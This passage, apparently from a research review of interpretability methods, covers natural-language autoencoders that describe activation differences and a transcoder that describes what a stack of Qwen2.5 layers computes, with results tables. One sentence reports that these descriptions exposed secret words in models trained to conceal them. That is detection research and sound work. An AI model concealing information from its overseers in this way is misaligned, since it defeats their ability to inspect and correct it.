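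These combinations still resemble ordinary activations, because adding two vectors and subtracting one leaves the average activation in place. A plain difference between two activations cancels the average, which makes it more like an SAE direction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested such differences, using models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. The NLAs described the difference in activations between each model and its original, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs could often name a concept whose direction they had added to the model's activations.

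This makes it plausible that an NLA could describe feature directions, although neither experiment used an SAE. These descriptions would be easier to produce but still hard for a simulator to use, because a feature's direction doesn't indicate when the feature fires.

### Describing what a stack of layers does

An NLA describes the state at one layer, and a reader who wants to follow the computation needs to know what changed between layers. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural-language transcoder for this. The verbalizer receives the difference between the vectors at the end and the start of a stack of layers, and the reconstructor tries to recover that difference from the text:

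$$\delta = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

Hao's first experiment covers all 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. For the warm start, another language model saw the passage and the tokens that became more or less likely between the first vector and the last. It then wrote two or three points about what the layers had strengthened, suppressed or resolved. These are the results on 5,000 new examples:

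| | After the warm start | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence of next-token predictions | 5.57 | 2.22 |
| Same most likely token as the original | 11.9% | 29.5% |

Unlike the FVE figures for Claude, these results measure the effect on the model's predictions, apparently when the reconstructed difference replaces the real one. The text carried enough information to reproduce the model's top prediction on three tokens in ten. A KL divergence of 2.2 nats is still very large, equivalent to giving 11% probability to a token that the original model was certain of.

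Hao also checked 100 of the descriptions by hand. The prediction of what the model would do next was plausible in context in 48 of them, and the claims about which tokens had become more or less likely were correct in 48. Only 20 passed both tests, slightly fewer than the 23 expected if the two were unrelated. The transcoder did best where few continuations were possible, such as "of" after "ranks". It often predicted correctly that a date or a name was coming but got the date or name wrong. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, which might do better.

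Even an accurate description of this difference would leave out most of the computation, because the difference over the whole model mainly reflects the final prediction. In the Dallas example, a model that first computed "Texas" and a model that had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin could end with much the same vector, and so the same description. Using shorter stacks of layers would distinguish the two models, because "Texas" would appear partway through only the first. Hao started with the whole model because its behaviour seemed easier to describe than exactly what happens over a few layers.
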